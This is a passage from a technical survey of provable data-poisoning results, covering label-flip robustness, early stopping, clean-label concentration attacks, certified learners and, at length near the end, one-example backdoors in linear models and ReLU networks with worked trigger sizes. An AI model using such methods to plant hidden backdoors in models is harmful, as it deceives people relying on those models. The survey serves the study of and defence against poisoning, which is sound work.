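The theorem guarantees that training reaches a good network at some step, which may not be the last. For inputs of bounded density, the number of steps grows like 1/OPT³. When OPT = 1%, 1/OPT³ is a million, which must still be multiplied by constants and by a factor that can be as large as the input dimension.

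### Limits of the logistic loss

The √OPT rate reflects a limitation of linear logistic regression itself, not just of the proof. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) construct a two-dimensional distribution on which the exact minimiser of the expected loss has an error rate of at least √OPT/(60π). They place the mislabelled inputs far from the true boundary, where large weights would greatly increase the loss. This limits the length of the minimiser to order 1/√OPT. With weights of that length, correctly labelled inputs in a narrow band along the boundary still have low scores and so still contribute to the gradient. Because the band is asymmetric, these inputs tilt the classifier by an angle of order √OPT.

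This lower bound concerns only the rate. At OPT = 1% it equals 0.05%, but every linear classifier already has an error of at least 1%. The bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%.

Ji and colleagues also show two ways to reach an error rate of order OPT · ln(1/OPT), which is 4.6% for OPT = 1%, ignoring constant factors. Logistic regression alone reaches this rate if the density of the inputs changes gradually with their direction, a condition that their lopsided band violates. Otherwise, a second round of training can start from the logistic solution and use the loss max(0, −z), which penalises only mistakes. Some assumption about the inputs is necessary. Ji and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and others in which the logistic minimiser has an error rate as high as 1 − OPT.

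### Stopping before the network fits the flips

The theorems so far apply only to training with one pass over the data. With many passes, a large network can eventually fit every flipped label. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that gradient descent fits the correct labels before the flipped ones if the data form tight clusters.

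In their model, inputs of length 1 lie within a small distance r of one of K cluster centres, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and different classes differ by at least Δ. An attacker may change up to a share ρ of the labels in each cluster, choosing them after seeing all the data. The two-layer network has a smooth activation and trains on the squared loss. If ρ is at most Δ/8, r is small enough and the network is wide enough, then after some number of steps, at most of order K, the network predicts the true label of every input within r of a centre, including the training examples whose labels the attacker changed. The required width depends on the number and arrangement of the clusters but not on n.

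Inputs in the same cluster have nearly the same gradients, so the first training steps can fit only the cluster's average label. If the true label is +1 and the attacker flips 20% of the labels to −1, the average is 0.6, which is still closer to +1. The average stays closer to the true label as long as the attacker flips less than 50% of the cluster's labels. For labels ±1, the theorem's guarantee covers flips of only up to 25%, which leaves room for approximation errors in the proof. With ten classes evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the guarantee covers only up to 2.8%.

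Li and colleagues also prove that the weights must move far to fit even one wrong label. If two inputs 0.01 apart have opposite labels, the model's output must change by 2 over that distance to fit both. The weights must therefore move a distance of order Δ/r from their starting values, which takes gradient descent many more steps.

The limit applies to each cluster separately, so it protects much better against scattered flips than against concentrated ones. If 60,000 examples form 100 equal clusters, the theorem still holds with 15,000 flips spread evenly across them. But an attacker can make the wrong label the majority in one cluster by flipping 301 of its 600 labels, which is 0.5% of the dataset.

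Li and colleagues randomly reassigned some of the training labels in MNIST and trained a four-layer network. When they stopped training early, the network predicted the true labels of nearly 100% of the training images, even with half of the labels reassigned (about 45% were wrong, since a random label is sometimes right). After 200 passes, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on the true labels dropped. A practitioner needs a held-out set to know when to stop. That set may also contain flips if they are random, because random flips don't change which network is best on average, but this isn't guaranteed if an attacker chooses the flips.

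### Networks that fit every flip without harm

In very high dimensions, fitting the flipped labels can be harmless. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, study inputs of the form x = yu + noise, where the vector u separates the two classes. As with adversarial label noise, the flip probability may depend on the input, but its average β must be below a small constant. Gradient descent trains a two-layer network with a smoothed leaky ReLU until the training loss is as small as desired, so the network fits every label, including the flipped ones. Its error rate on equally noisy test data is still at most

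β + 2 exp(−n‖u‖⁴/(Cd)),

where d is the input dimension and C is a constant. The first term is unavoidable if flips are random, because test labels flip too.

In high dimensions, the noise parts of any two inputs are almost at right angles. The network can therefore fit a flipped label along a direction that hardly affects any other input, while the contributions of all the clean examples add up along u. Frei and colleagues show that the losses on all examples fall at similar rates, so the flipped examples never dominate training. The theorem holds at any width, and the weights move far from their starting values, so the result doesn't rely on the neural tangent kernel. Chatterji and Long had earlier analysed the maximum-margin linear classifier on the same kind of data. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier when the classes are separable.

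Ordinary image data is far from meeting these conditions. The dimension must be at least of order n² ln(n/p). For n = 60,000 and p = 0.01 that is 5.6 × 10¹⁰, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Even 100 examples need a dimension of about 92,000, ignoring constants. In the clustered data of Li and colleagues, by contrast, a test input lies close to many training inputs, and fitting a flipped label changes predictions on nearby inputs. In their MNIST experiments, accuracy falls as the network fits the wrong labels, which suggests that MNIST is closer to the clustered case.

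### Distorted outputs in regression

In regression the labels are real numbers, so an attacker can shift them instead of flipping them. In *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020) assume that the true outputs come from a network of known form with unknown weights w*. The network averages several leaky ReLU units that share one trainable weight vector. A single ReLU and some simple convolutional networks are special cases. For each input x, with probability β(x), the attacker can add any number of absolute value at most θ to the true output.

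Their algorithm, Neuro-Tron, replaces the gradient step by

w ← w + η M · (average of (y − f_w(x)) x over a small batch),

where M is a fixed matrix. Unlike the gradient of the squared loss, this update leaves out the derivative of the activation, so it keeps moving the weights even where a ReLU is inactive and its gradient is zero. It works because Karmakar and colleagues assume that x and −x are equally likely. A ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the |z| part contributes equal and opposite updates for x and −x. On average, a single ReLU with M equal to the identity matrix therefore trains like linear regression with half the step size.

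With probability at least 1 − p, the final weights lie within

θ/√(pc)

of w*, after a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. For a single ReLU, c = λ/b − 1, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix and b is the average of β(x)‖x‖. For 100-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs and a 1% attack probability, c is about 9. Distortions of up to θ = 0.1 then move the weights by at most 0.15 with 95% confidence, or 0.33 with 99% confidence. Confidence is expensive here because the proof bounds only the mean squared distance and then applies Markov's inequality.

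The theorem applies only when c is positive, so in this example it covers attack probabilities only up to about 10%. That limit appears to come from one step of the proof, which bounds a product 2ab by a² + b². Weighting the two squares differently would remove the limit.

Karmakar and colleagues argue that the bound is nearly optimal when the attacker can distort every output. The attacker can pick other weights w′ and answer every query as if they were the true weights w*. For a single ReLU with inputs of length at most R, this requires distortions of at most R‖w′ − w*‖. Any algorithm that recovers the correct weights from clean data will then return w′, so its error can be as large as θ/R. The bound therefore has the right dependence on θ, but it does not follow from this argument that the bound must grow like 1/√p.

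Karmakar and colleagues also give a condition under which the trained network's mean squared error is smaller than θ², where θ is the largest distortion of a single label. In the Gaussian example with 95% confidence, this condition holds only if the attacker distorts fewer than one label in 20,000.

### The fewest flips that change one prediction

None of these results gives the number of chosen flips needed to change one particular prediction. Gupta and colleagues measure this number as a dataset's robustness for a test point. It equals the fewest training errors made by any linear classifier that gives the test point the label the attacker wants. The attacker can flip exactly the labels this classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then fits every label in the altered dataset.

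They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof translates the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points of a network, or graph, that touch all its links. Take a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3:

- Each corner becomes a training input with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, labelled −1.
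- Each link becomes an input with a 1 for both of its corners and a 1 in an extra coordinate, labelled +1.
- The test point has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants the label −1.

Without an offset, the weight on the extra coordinate must be negative. A link can keep its label +1 only if at least one of its corners has a positive weight, so the attacker must flip that corner's label. Flipping a link's own label does no better than flipping one of its corners. The attacker therefore needs two flips for the triangle, which is the size of its smallest vertex cover.

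The construction in the published proof sketch fails when the model has an offset, which the sketch allows. With all weights equal to 1 and an offset of −1.5, the model gives every training point and the test point the labels the attacker wants, without any flips. Adding more copies of the all-zero input with label +1 than there are corners repairs the construction, so the theorem still holds. The offset must then be positive unless the attacker flips all the copies.

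NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but Gupta and colleagues compute bounds for real datasets. To find an upper bound on the number of label flips needed, they add many copies of the test point with the wanted label to the training data and train an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives the test point that label, the bound is the number of errors it makes on the original data.

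The lower bound is computed by splitting the data into groups, finding the exact minimum number of flips for each group with an integer program, and adding up the results. Any classifier that meets the attacker's requirement makes at least the minimum number of errors in each group, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum for the whole dataset. But a group with no more examples than features can usually be fitted without any flips, in which case it adds nothing to the bound. One sentiment dataset, SST, has 6,920 sentences with 768 features each. Even with only 20 groups, each group has just 346 sentences, and the average lower bound is zero.

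The two bounds are far apart on most of the 15 datasets. These are averages over test points for six of them:

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of test points that got the wanted label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
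| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo, text features from a language model | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The smallest ratio between the bounds is about 4, for Emo. For the census data the ratio is 29, and the lower bound varies widely around its average, from zero for most test points to above 500 for 5% of them.

The last column shows the results after Gupta and colleagues made the flips that give the upper bound and trained a new classifier. The flips guarantee that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it, and on the digits training usually produced a different classifier.

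Robustness in this sense can also overstate how many flips a real attack needs. Suppose 100 training examples have the same input as the test point, 51 labelled +1 and 49 labelled −1. A learner that follows the majority predicts +1, and two flips change its prediction. But a classifier can fit all 100 labels and predict −1 only if every label is −1, so the robustness for the label −1 is 51.

The experiments show signs of the same effect. Gupta and colleagues compared their tool with IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss. On the loan data, IP-Relabel returned 42 flips on average for the 60% of test points where it found an answer, while the average lower bound over all test points is 111. The two averages cover different test points, and IP-Relabel's flips produced the wanted label less than half the time. Still, a high lower bound on robustness doesn't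 guarantee that a particular trained model will keep its prediction. That guarantee requires a certificate that accounts for the training algorithm.

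## What correctly labelled poison can do to any learner

Most of the bounds so far are each specific to one training algorithm, so a different algorithm might resist the same attack better. But some attacks work against every learner, even when all the poisoned examples have correct labels. Their strength depends on whether the attacker can replace existing examples or only add new ones.

### Turning a rare failure into a likely one

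*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) studies an attacker who replaces some of the training examples. Suppose a deterministic learner, trained on n clean examples, misclassifies a particular test point with probability q over the random draw of the training set. The attacker looks at the actual training set, finds the clean training set that causes this error and differs from the actual one in the fewest examples, and makes those substitutions. Every label in the result is correct, since the new set is itself a possible clean training set.

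The attack needs few substitutions because of a phenomenon called concentration of measure. When the n examples are independent draws, almost every training set lies within about √n substitutions of any collection of training sets that isn't extremely rare. In a version due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, if the collection has probability q, the chance that a random training set is more than b substitutions away from it is at most

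e^(−b²/n)/q.

Setting this equal to p gives

b = √(n ln(1/(qp))).

With this budget, the attacker raises the failure probability from q to at least 1 − p. For q = p = 0.01, the formula gives 303 substitutions when n = 10,000 and 3,034 when n = 1,000,000, so the share of the data replaced falls from 3% to 0.3%.

A counting example shows where √n comes from. Suppose half of inputs are of type A, and the learner fails if more than 5,116 of its 10,000 training inputs are of this type. This happens about 1% of the time without an attack. The number of type-A inputs has a standard deviation of 50, so 99% of training sets contain at least 4,884 of them. The attacker can make the learner fail on all of these sets with 233 substitutions or fewer, which is not far below the general figure of 303.

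Making the original failure rarer helps little unless it becomes extremely rare. With n = 1,000,000, lowering q from 1% to one in a million raises the budget only from 3,034 to 4,292. But if q falls exponentially with n, the attacker needs a constant share of the data, about 10% for q = e^(−0.01n).

The failure can be any event that the training set determines, such as an overall error rate above 5%. For a randomized learner, it can be misclassifying the test point with probability at least 1/2. The attacker must know the learner, the data distribution and the true labelling rule, and the proof places no limit on computing time.

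### An efficient attack

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an attack that runs in time polynomial in n, 1/q and 1/p, with the same budget up to a constant factor. The attack goes through the examples in order and tracks the probability that the learner will fail if all later examples are clean. It replaces the current example if some correctly labelled substitute would raise this probability by a factor of at least e^λ, or if keeping the current example would lower it by at least that factor.

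If the attacker knows these probabilities exactly, failure becomes certain, and the expected number of substitutions is at most ln(1/q)/λ + nλ/2. The best choice of λ reduces this bound to √(2n ln(1/q)), which is again 303 for n = 10,000 and q = 0.01.

A polynomial-time attack can still be impractical. In this example λ is 0.03, so the attacker must detect relative changes of about 3% in a failure probability that starts at 1%. Estimating the probability that precisely by simulation takes more than 100,000 training runs, and the attacker must repeat this for many possible substitutes at each of 10,000 steps. Attacks built for particular models can require far less computation.

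This attack decides on each example without seeing the later ones, but its power depends on choosing which examples to change. In an older model called p-tampering, the attacker instead gains control of each example independently with a fixed probability p, which is different from the failure probability above. Mahloujifar and colleagues recount that such an attacker can always raise the error of a deterministic learner by an amount of order p.

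The general guarantee can't be much stronger, because a learner's prediction may depend only on its first example. With a tampering rate of 3%, such a learner's failure probability can rise only from 1% to about 4%. An attacker who can choose which example to change can raise it further by replacing the first one.

### Adding examples without removing any

In the setting of Blum and colleagues, some classifier in the class labels everything correctly, so a learner can fit the clean data and the correctly labelled poison perfectly. Because the attacker can only add examples, any classifier that fits the poisoned data also fits all n clean examples. If n is large enough, every classifier that fits the clean examples has a low error rate, so the additions can't raise the overall error much. For linear classifiers in the plane, a standard bound shows that about 28,000 clean examples keep the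 error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, whatever the attacker adds.

This protection doesn't extend to learners that leave some training examples misclassified. Suppose every true label is +1, and a logistic model without an offset has weights of length at most D. If the attacker adds enough copies of the input (0.1, 0.5), the best-fitting weights point almost exactly in that direction. The model then misclassifies the input (0.1, −0.1), even though the weights (D, 0) would classify everything correctly. If 20% of the clean inputs are (0.1, −0.1), the error rate rises to 20%.

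The attackable rate is the share of test points on which the attacker could cause a mistake. It can be high even when the learner's error rate is low, because the attacker can prepare different poison for each point. It is always at least the error rate, since the attacker may add nothing. For a learner that fits all its data, it is at most the probability that a test point x falls in the disagreement region, the set of inputs that some two perfectly fitting classifiers would label differently.

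### Linear classifiers with and without a margin

If the data may lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. Blum and colleagues prove this in three dimensions with two circles on a sphere:

1. The true boundary is a plane at distance 1/2 from the centre of a sphere of radius 1. It cuts the sphere in a circle. All the clean data lie on this circle and have the label +1, while the rest of the sphere outside the small cap bounded by the circle has the label −1.
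2. To attack a test point x on the circle, the attacker rotates the circle by 180 degrees about the line through x and the centre of the sphere. The new circle touches the old one only at x.
3. The attacker adds n random points from the new circle with the label −1, which is correct.

The learner now has n positive examples on one circle and n negative examples on another. The same data could have arisen if the negative circle were the real one and the attacker had added the positive examples. The point x would then be negative. If both cases are equally likely, every learner misclassifies x with probability 1/2, however large n is. (The full proof shifts one boundary slightly, so that points on a boundary always count as positive.)

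Low attackable rates are possible when the data have a margin γ, the smallest distance from any data point to the true boundary. If the input space is divided into cells of diameter less than γ, a cell that contains a clean data point can't reach the boundary. All correctly labelled examples in that cell therefore have the same label, including any that the attacker adds. A learner that copies the label of a training example in the test point's cell can't be attacked in cells where it has clean data. But in d dimensions, covering a ball of radius 1 takes at least (2/γ)^d cells. For γ = 1/16 and d = 10 that is about 10¹⁵, and the learner needs clean examples in most of the cells where test points fall.

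In two dimensions, a much less demanding method works. The learner tries directions for the boundary in a fixed binary search and stops at the first one that fits the data. Correctly labelled additions can lengthen the search but can't change its path. With a margin, every direction the search tries is safe after only a few more steps. For γ = 1/16, the bound of Blum and colleagues requires about 680,000 examples for an attackable rate of 1% with 99% confidence, about 24 times the number needed for an error rate of 1%.

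In high dimensions, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension d, whatever the learner. For the same margin and d > 256, there are problems on which every learner needs more than e^((d−1)/128)/(192r) examples to bring the expected attackable rate down to r. For r = 1%, this bound is only 236 examples when d = 784, the dimension of an MNIST image, but about 14 billion when d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

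A support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin on the training data, can need billions of training examples to resist an attacker who adds only one. In the construction by Blum and colleagues, the positive inputs lie on half of a high-dimensional sphere. The attacker places a negative example close to the test point, just across the true boundary. Random points on such a sphere are nearly at right angles to each other, so all the positive training examples are much farther away, and the learned boundary puts the test point on the negative side. With d = 3,072 and fewer than about 3.4 billion examples, the expected attackable rate stays above 1%.

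### A limited number of additions

If the attacker can add at most k examples, the learner can split the data at random into 10k + 1 blocks, train one classifier on each and take the majority vote. This gives a guarantee for any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension v, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, v is d + 1.

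The attacker can affect at most k blocks. The vote is wrong only if at least 5k + 1 classifiers err, and at least 4k + 1 of those must have been trained on clean blocks. The attackable rate is therefore at most about 2.5 times the error rate of a classifier trained on one clean block. That error rate is of order vk/n, up to a logarithm. Blum and colleagues construct classes for which no learner can do better than order vk/n.

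The vote works just as well if the added examples have wrong labels. So for a fixed number of additions, requiring the attacker to use correct labels doesn't make the learner's task fundamentally easier in the worst case, although it can help for particular classes or algorithms.

If the split stays fixed, a substitution affects only one block, so the vote limits the damage from √n substitutions. This is consistent with the concentration argument because voting makes failures extremely rare, and the argument's budget grows as failures become rarer. With n = 60,000 and k = 100, there are 1,001 blocks of 59 examples. If each block's classifier is wrong on a test point with probability 10%, the majority is wrong with probability at most about e^(−511). The concentration budget for p = 0.01 is then about 5,600 substitutions, compared with 743 for a learner that fails 1% of the time.

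If k is a fixed fraction of n, the bound of order vk/n does not shrink with more data. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that in this case linear classifiers through the origin cannot be learned robustly without assumptions about the data distribution. In the paper's experiments, more accurate methods such as convolutional networks were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and neither dropout nor an L2 penalty helped.

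### Predictions with a guarantee of correctness

A learner can also report how much poisoning each prediction can withstand. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, call a learner robustly reliable if it returns each label with a level ε, and the label is correct whenever the attacker has changed at most a fraction ε of the training data. The attacker may alter both inputs and labels and may know the test point. As before, some classifier in the class must label all clean data correctly.

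This is stronger than a guarantee that an attack can't change the prediction. No attack can change the predictions of a learner that always predicts −1, but that learner is wrong on every positive input.

To compute the level for a test point x, the learner finds the fewest training errors that any classifier in the class can make while labelling x positive, and the fewest that any can make while labelling x negative. If the two numbers are equal, the learner abstains. Otherwise it returns the label with fewer errors, and the level is the larger number minus 1, divided by n. If the attacker changed k examples, the true classifier makes at most k errors on the poisoned data, so any label that requires more than k errors must be wrong.

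For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 20, with 1 to 10 labelled negative and 11 to 20 positive, and let each classifier label everything above some threshold positive. A classifier can label 14.5 positive without making any errors, but one that labels it negative must also mislabel 11, 12, 13 and 14. The learner therefore returns +1 with level 3/20. At 10.5 it abstains, because classifiers with no errors can give either label.

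An attacker can lower the level without causing a wrong answer. If the attacker relabels 11 and 12 as negative, the level at 14.5 drops to 1/20. No learner could safely report 2/20 here, because the same data would result if the true threshold were 14.7, making 14.5 negative, and the attacker had relabelled 13 and 14 as positive. Balcan and colleagues prove in general that a point's level stays at ε or above after every permitted attack exactly when all classifiers that differ from the true one on at most a share 2ε of the clean training inputs give that point the same label. No other learner with this guarantee can cover more points.

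For linear classifiers through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the uncovered share of inputs is at most π√d(2ε + s), where d is the input dimension, ε is the poisoned fraction of the training data and s is a sampling error. With d = 9, 1% poison and s = 0.1%, the learner covers over 80% of inputs, but getting s that low requires on the order of ten million examples. With d = 784, the formula guarantees 80% coverage only if the poisoned fraction is below about 0.1%.

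Gupta and colleagues showed that the number of errors needed for the rejected label is hard to compute exactly for linear classifiers. Their lower bounds on this number would give safe levels here, although many of them are zero. Their upper bounds could overstate the level. Balcan and colleagues avoid this difficulty when the examples the attacker controls are chosen at random, using a polynomial-time method for a family of input distributions that includes the standard Gaussian.

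If the attacker must use correct labels, the true classifier fits the poisoned data perfectly, so a learner that answers only when all perfectly fitting classifiers agree never makes a mistake. Adding examples can only make it answer more often, but replacing examples can make it abstain. If it abstains on a test point for 1% of clean training sets of size 10,000, an attacker can raise that share to 99% by replacing 303 examples.

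Such caution can also make a learner useless. In the two-circle example, the learner abstains on every point it hasn't seen, even without an attack. Blum and colleagues leave open how many examples a learner needs to keep both its abstention rate and its attackable rate low.

### Why the bounds for SGD still hold

Theorem 2.2 of Wang and colleagues implies that total gradient corruption of order √n adds no significant excess risk to a linear model. Yet a similar number of substitutions can make a failure almost certain. The two results usually concern different errors. If the failure is a mistake on one test point, it hardly affects the average loss. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't contradict defences that bound a classifier's overall risk.

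If the failure is a high overall risk, the difference comes from how rarely clean training produces it. Suppose D = G = 1 and n = 10,000, and the attacker makes 303 substitutions, each of which changes a gradient by at most 2. Theorem 2.2 then limits the expected excess risk to about 0.2. If clean training gave an excess risk above 0.4 with probability 1%, the attack of Etesami and colleagues, with exact probabilities, could make that outcome certain. The expected excess risk would then exceed 0.4, contradicting the theorem, so clean training must produce such a bad model less than 1% of the time.

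The same reasoning applies to individual predictions. With the strongly convex loss considered earlier, replacing 600 of 60,000 examples can't change the prediction on a unit-length input whose clean score is above 0.1 or below −0.1. If the true label is positive and the score is above 0.1 for 99% of clean training sets, the concentration inequality implies that the learner misclassifies this input for at most 0.25% of clean training sets.

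The clean-label theorems for wide networks let the attacker move each input only a tiny distance, whereas a substitution can replace it with any other input of the same class. An attacker limited to tiny perturbations may not be able to produce any of the unlucky training sets. The two-circle attack adds as many examples as there are clean ones, so half of the updates in a single pass of SGD would use poisoned data, and Theorem 2.2 gives no useful bound.

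## Backdoors planted by a single example

A bound on clean error applies only to inputs drawn from the clean distribution. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger to test inputs, which can make them unlike anything in that distribution, so a model with excellent clean accuracy may still predict the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single added training example can plant such a backdoor, even if the attacker has seen none of the clean data.

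### A direction that clean data don't use

Suppose that one pixel has the value 0 in every clean image. A learner fits a linear classifier by minimising the regularised hinge loss

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y w · x),

where a larger C means a weaker penalty on the weights. The clean data give no reason to put weight on the unused pixel, so the penalty keeps its weight at zero. Now the attacker adds one example with label +1 in which this pixel has the value r and all the others are 0. The objective splits into two independent problems. The other weights depend only on the clean data, as before, while the weight c on the unused pixel minimises

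½c² + C · max(0, 1 − cr).

If r exceeds 1/√C, the solution is c = 1/r. With C = 1 and r = 2, the weight c is 0.5, so setting the pixel to 8 at test time adds 4 to the score and turns a clean score of −3 into +1. Inputs without the trigger get exactly the same scores as before, so the clean error doesn't change and no test on clean data can reveal the backdoor.

Peinemann and colleagues proved this equivalence for any direction in which clean inputs have no component. They also checked it by adding a coordinate that was 0 in every clean example. The clean and poisoned models' predictions on 100 test inputs agreed to two decimal places.

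### A random direction

An attacker who doesn't know of an unused direction can pick one at random, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed input. In the theorem for linear classifiers, the n clean inputs have length at most R, and the trained model's scores on clean inputs lie between −B and B. The attacker draws a random unit vector u and adds the input ru with label +1. Let τ be a number larger than the size of the cosine between u and every clean training input. If

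r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

the trained classifier gives the poisoned input a score of at least 1. The trigger adds B · ru to a test input. This raises the score by at least B, so the classifier predicts +1 for every clean input that carries the trigger.

To prove this, suppose that the minimiser w gave the poisoned input a score below 1. The inner product of the objective's gradient with ru would then have three parts:

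- the penalty contributes less than 1;
- the clean examples contribute at most CnτRr, even if all of them pull against the poison;
- the poisoned example contributes −Cr².

When r satisfies the condition, the sum is negative. But the gradient at a minimiser must be zero (for the hinge loss, some subgradient must be zero), so w can't be the minimiser. The result also holds for software that solves the dual problem, because it reaches the same minimiser.

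For n = 1,000, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.17, the required length is just over 170 times that of the longest clean example. In d = 784 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed input has a standard deviation of 0.036, so the cosines with all 1,000 clean examples are below 0.17 with probability at least 99.8%. With 60,000 examples and the same τ, the required length rises to 10,200 times that of the longest clean example, and the lower bound on the probability falls to about 90%.

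Most of this length guards against the unlikely case that every clean example opposes the poison with the largest permitted cosine. The average size of the cosine is 0.028, which would give a length of about 29.

An attacker can also use more examples instead of a longer one. Together, m copies of the poison contribute −Cmr², and the required length falls to roughly nτR/m. In the example above, 170 copies of length just over 1 can replace one example of length 170.

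### What the poison adds to a very long trigger

The theorem guarantees a weight of only 1/r ≈ 0.006 along u. The backdoor works because the trigger is B times as long as the poison. If B = 5, the trigger has length 850, while the image it covers has length at most 1.

Such a long trigger also shifts the scores of an unpoisoned classifier. If the clean weight vector has length 5, its component along a random direction is typically about 0.18 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. When this component is above 0.006, the clean classifier already gives the poisoned input a score of at least 1, so the poison has zero loss and doesn't change the classifier. This happens for nearly half of all random directions, and the trigger then works without the poison. In the other cases, the poison makes the component positive, which lets the attacker choose the trigger and the target label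 before training and without access to the model.

The attacker needs to know R, n, C, B, the architecture and the learning algorithm, but not any individual example. B is the hardest to know in advance. The objective equals C(n + 1) at w = 0, so the trained weights have length at most √(2C(n + 1)), which is a safe value for B. For n = 1,000 and C = 1, this value is 45, and a trigger based on it would have length 7,600.

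Linear regression is harder to attack, because the trigger must produce a particular value and not just a sign. Peinemann and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the poisoned model and adjust the trigger to each input. The gradient of the squared loss also shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. The poison must have length about 3,400 to bring the prediction within 0.1 of a label of 1, with B = 1 and the other values as before.

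This is not a clean-label attack in the strict sense, because the attacker chooses the label of a random vector that need not resemble any real example, and the label doesn't have to agree with any true labelling rule. Peinemann and colleagues say they don't study detection. A simple check on input length would remove an example 170 times as long as the rest.

### The lengths that sufficed on real data

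An earlier version of the paper placed the poison in the direction in which the data vary least, which requires more knowledge than a random draw. These are averages over five random splits, with a poisoned example of length 10:

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label, clean model | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label, poisoned model |
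|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam detection) | 82.9% | 81.8% | 18.3% | 100% |
| Phishing (website data) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 0.02% | 100% |

The 18.3% for the clean Spambase model has a standard deviation of 36.7 percentage points. One split with about 92% and four with 0% would give these figures, so the trigger may have worked without any poison on one of the five splits.

In the 2026 revision, a poisoned example no longer than the longest clean one was enough to plant a backdoor on Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, a regression dataset of voice measurements. The trigger also stayed within that length on Spambase but was about four times as long on CIFAR-10. For Spambase, with about 2,000 training examples and 57 features, the theorem would require a length roughly 1,100 times that of the longest clean example to guarantee success with 99% probability. A length check that stops the provable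 attack would therefore miss some of the attacks that worked in practice.

Clean performance changed little, although Peinemann and colleagues report a modest drop in some cases. Their general theorem bounds the clean risk by n/(n − 1) times the risk on a mixture of one part poison to n − 1 parts clean data. For n = 1,000 the factor is 1.001, but the bound is small only if the learner still does well on the mixture. The theorem doesn't show that it does, so it doesn't explain why clean performance changed so little.

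### ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend the attack to ReLU networks with any number of layers and no offsets. The networks are trained on the squared loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random initial values, much as in the kernel approach to two-layer networks. If the poisoned example is a long enough vector, the network's output on it rises above 1 − φ, where φ is a chosen tolerance.

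High dimension helps the attacker less here than in a linear model. A wide random ReLU layer raises a cosine of 0.17 between two inputs to about 0.41, and a second layer raises it to about 0.55. Even inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer. The clean examples therefore interfere with the poison whatever the input dimension, and the required length again grows in proportion to n.

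The published length condition also appears to contain a slip. It multiplies the poison's pull by 1 − φ, but the remaining error on the poison may be as small as φ while the output is below 1 − φ. Replacing 1 − φ with φ would make the required length about nine times as large for φ = 0.1.

Once the network has learned the poison, a trigger with a larger norm has a stronger effect, because scaling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms scales its output by the same factor. The attacker also needs a local Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the clean image under the trigger can change the output.

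In the experiments, one example was enough to make the networks assign the attacker's label to every triggered test input. The networks had three hidden layers for MNIST and Covertype (a dataset of forest types) and five for CIFAR-10, with 64 to 2,048 units per layer. The theorem requires a width of order ω⁴/δ⁴, where ω measures the extent of the data and δ is the permitted distortion in each layer. For 1,000 unit-length inputs at right angles to each other, ω is about 6.5, so δ = 0.1 would require about 18 million units, ignoring constants. The experiments suggest that the attack also works at widths far below those the proof covers.

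### Why the SGD bounds don't prevent this

Replacing one ordinary example with a poisoned one of length 170 can change a hinge-loss gradient by up to 171. Theorem 2.2 of Wang and colleagues still holds, but with n = 1,000, D = 5 and G = 1 it bounds the excess risk by about 70, even though the risk can't rise by more than 10. Most of the bound comes from Z, the largest single corruption. The clean-label theorems for wide networks don't apply to this example because they cover only tiny perturbations.

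Limiting every training input to length 1 restores a useful bound on how much the poison can raise clean risk, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor. With C = 1, one poisoned example of length 1 in an unused direction is enough to produce a weight of 1 in that direction. The example's term in Theorem 2.2 is at most 0.02, and its true effect on clean risk is zero. The error appears only on triggered inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover. Rescaling test inputs to length 1 wouldn't help, because it never changes the sign of w · x. Capping each pixel's value could help, because it limits how much a trigger can change the score.

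The guarantee from strong convexity has the same gap, because an attack that moves the weights by only 0.1 can still change the score of an input of norm 850 by 85.

Training for a single pass weakens the attack. With a step size of 0.03, one update on a poisoned example of length 1 leaves a weight of 0.03 in an unused direction, compared with 1 at the exact minimiser, so the attacker needs a trigger about 30 times as long.

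### How much poison earlier theory required

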